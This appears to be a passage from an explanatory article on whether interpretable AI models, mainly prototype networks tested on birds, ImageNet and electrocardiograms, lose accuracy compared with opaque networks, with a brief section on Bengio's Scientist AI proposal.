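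ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone, and it was more accurate with the two oldest backbones. On cars, the difference was at most 3 points.

The researchers obtained these figures after cropping every photograph to the bird, using boxes that people had drawn. On full photographs, the three backbones they tested were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate, so ProtoPNet's users would have to crop their photographs in the same way or accept more errors. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped birds to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time, but it also raised the number of prototypes a user had to deal with from 2,000 to 6,000.

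Newer prototype networks are more accurate, mainly because they have better backbones. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave the backbone exactly as it was and train only what comes after it. Their program first groups similar latent patches and learns one prototype for each group, without using any labels. It then learns how much each prototype counts toward each class. Their comparison on birds includes several earlier networks:

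| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoQuant | Other prototype networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | PIP-Net 82.0%, ProtoPool 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | PIP-Net 84.3%, LucidPPN 81.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | ProtoViT 85.4%, ProtoPFormer 84.9% |

With the two newer backbones, ProtoQuant loses less than one point of accuracy. ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny is about three points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, so the choice of backbone now matters more than the choice between prototypes and an ordinary network.

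Other designs lose much more accuracy on some tasks. PIP-Net, built on ConvNeXt-Tiny, identified the breed correctly in 80.8% of dog images, compared with 92.0% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny network. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, still describe matching the accuracy of opaque models as an unresolved problem, especially for images.

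Prototypes need not add much training time. Keeping the backbone fixed during training cut the time for one pass through the bird photographs from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds on a powerful processor, so thirty passes take about six minutes.

### Everyday photographs

Bird species are difficult to tell apart, but all birds have heads, wings and tails that a prototype can match. ImageNet, the standard test of general image recognition, has 1,000 categories, including school buses, beagles and valleys, and a valley has no such parts.

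Most prototype networks have never been publicly tested at ImageNet scale. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) looked for downloadable ImageNet-trained versions of ProtoPNet, PIP-Net, ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer and found none. The published versions of PIP-Net and ProtoViT cover only birds and cars. Anyone who wants to check how these designs explain everyday photographs would first have to train one.

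Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant on ImageNet and compared it with InfoDisent, an earlier method that also adds prototypes to a finished backbone:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 67.8% | 77.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

On ImageNet, InfoDisent loses only about two percentage points of accuracy with the transformer ViT-B/16, but 13 with ResNet-50, where it makes about 68% more errors than the ordinary network. ProtoQuant loses between one and three points, though for the transformer it used a slightly altered backbone that scored 80.7% without prototypes. So prototypes can work on ImageNet with a moderate loss of accuracy, but a method that does well with one backbone may not do well with another.

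ProtoQuant's prototypes also give a weaker guarantee than ProtoPNet's, because the training patches shown beside them are only illustrations, as in PIP-Net.

Tredowicz and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy with a post-hoc explanation. They leave the network unchanged and build a scorecard for one of its classes. The school bus scorecard gives points for things like wheels, rows of windows and yellow panels if they cover enough of the image, and an image needs five points to count as a school bus. An example bus gets 14 points and an ambulance gets two. On 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards matched the network's decisions 98.4% of the time, with the images it accepted and those it rejected weighted equally.

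However, most of the rejected images were easy. Among images from the five categories most similar to the target, the cards rejected only 62% of those the network rejected. In a user study, people who had studied a card and six solved examples correctly predicted the network's yes-or-no answers 60.4% of the time.

Each class needs its own card, which takes 10 to 25 minutes to produce after some preparation. Producing cards for all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take one to two and a half weeks. The card is also an imitation of the network, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies.

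### The cost of the prototype layer itself

Comparisons between prototype networks and ordinary ones often mix up the effect of the prototypes with differences in training. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, provide a cleaner test on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained a prototype network on a large collection of ECGs without using diagnoses, then adapted it to six other datasets. They did the same with a network that had the same encoder (the part that produces the latent vectors) and the same kind of training, but no prototypes. The scores use the same scale as the medical comparisons above, averaged over the possible diagnoses or outcomes:

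| Dataset | With prototypes | Without prototypes | Best opaque model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| ZZU pECG | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.837 |
| PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.930 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.915 |
| CODE-15% | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.970 |

Using prototypes lowered the score by at most 0.034, and on two datasets did not lower it at all. The prototype network trails the best opaque model by more, up to 0.070, but much of that gap comes from better encoders and training. Retraining the encoder for each dataset raised the prototype network's scores on all six datasets, for example from 0.881 to 0.911 on PTB-XL.

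Adding prototypes can also close the accuracy gap. On EchoNext, the network started with 14 prototypes for each diagnosis. With 83 for each, it matched the accuracy of the version without prototypes when it had at least 8,000 training examples. But that is almost 1,000 prototypes across 12 diagnoses, which makes the network as a whole harder to understand.

Prototype networks don't consistently need more labeled data than ordinary networks. Song and colleagues also trained both kinds from scratch on small samples. With 256 examples from EchoNext, the prototype network scored 0.702 and the ordinary one 0.667. With 273 from PTB-XL, the prototype network scored 0.618 and the ordinary one 0.715. Learning the prototypes in advance from unlabeled ECGs and then retraining raised the prototype network's scores to 0.739 on EchoNext and 0.768 on PTB-XL. This matters in medicine, where ECGs are plentiful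 but expert labels are expensive.

### Text and language models

Researchers began applying prototypes to sequences soon after ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues mention a network by Ming and others that combined prototypes with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The propaganda detector that Das and colleagues tested on people is a later example for text. It makes one decision per sentence, much as ProtoPNet makes one per photograph.

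A language model chooses each word or piece of a word from tens of thousands of options. A prototype network with ten prototypes for each of 50,000 words would need half a million prototypes. Showing the ten best matches for every word of a 300-word answer would produce 3,000 comparisons. A person could check some of these comparisons, but they would explain the choice of individual words, while users usually want to know why the model reached a conclusion.

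Prototypes for whole arguments or documents might be more useful, but it isn't obvious how to define similarity between them. Two legal arguments can share most of their words and reach opposite conclusions. A program could easily show users training documents that resemble a model's answer, but this would only be a post-hoc explanation. The text classifiers above therefore don't show that prototypes could replace the mechanism of a large language model.

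### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a plan for bringing Bayesian reasoning to the scale of modern AI. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. The aim is an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

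Scientist AI is meant to take all plausible theories into account:

P(answer) = ∑ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and gives a drug a 10% chance of causing harm, while another has a probability of 0.3 and gives it a 90% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. A system that used only the more probable theory would put it at 0.10 and might approve a dangerous drug.

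There are far too many possible theories to add up, for the same reason that exact calculation fails on large Bayesian networks. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train large neural networks to approximate the answer. This could let the method handle large problems again, but it also brings back some of the opacity. People might be able to read a theory and still not know whether the neural network had used it correctly. The 2025 proposal is a research plan and doesn't compare a working system's accuracy with that of current language models, so it can't show how much accuracy this approach would lose.

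### When the explanation has to be short and reliable

Researchers who claim that there is no trade-off usually compare only accuracy, and let the interpretable model use as many parts as it needs. ProtoQuant's accuracy on birds is 87.8% with all its prototypes, but 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues keep only the ten most important ones for each species. Further training with the smaller set raises it to 86.1%, about two points below the ordinary network.

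Prototypes that are easy to recognize may also reduce accuracy. Janusz and colleagues measured purity, or how consistently a prototype matches the same part of a bird, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIP-Net scored 0.93 and ProtoQuant 0.47, although ProtoQuant is more accurate. Part of the difference in purity comes from PIP-Net's finer grid of patches.

Song and colleagues found something similar when they asked seven final-year medical students to judge prototypes for PTB-XL. The students considered 91.4% of the prototypes learned without diagnoses to be good examples, compared with 66.4% of those from a network trained directly on the diagnoses. The network trained on diagnoses was more accurate, scoring 0.900 against 0.881. Making the highlighted regions trustworthy also lowered accuracy, by 0.7 to 3.2 points in Tomczyk and colleagues' network with isolated parts.

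"No trade-off" is therefore a reasonable claim for small, noisy tables with named variables, where a Bayesian network may lose no accuracy. For specialized photographs, the claim is nearly true of accuracy, but less so if the explanation must also be short, consistent and faithful. On ImageNet, even the better of the two methods above loses one to three points of accuracy. There is no comparable prototype network for writing text.

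Whether a two-point loss in accuracy is worthwhile depends on how people use the explanations. With ten prototypes per species, ProtoQuant makes about 14 errors per 100 birds, compared with just under 12 for the ordinary network. To make up the difference, users would have to catch about one in six of ProtoQuant's errors without overruling any correct answers.
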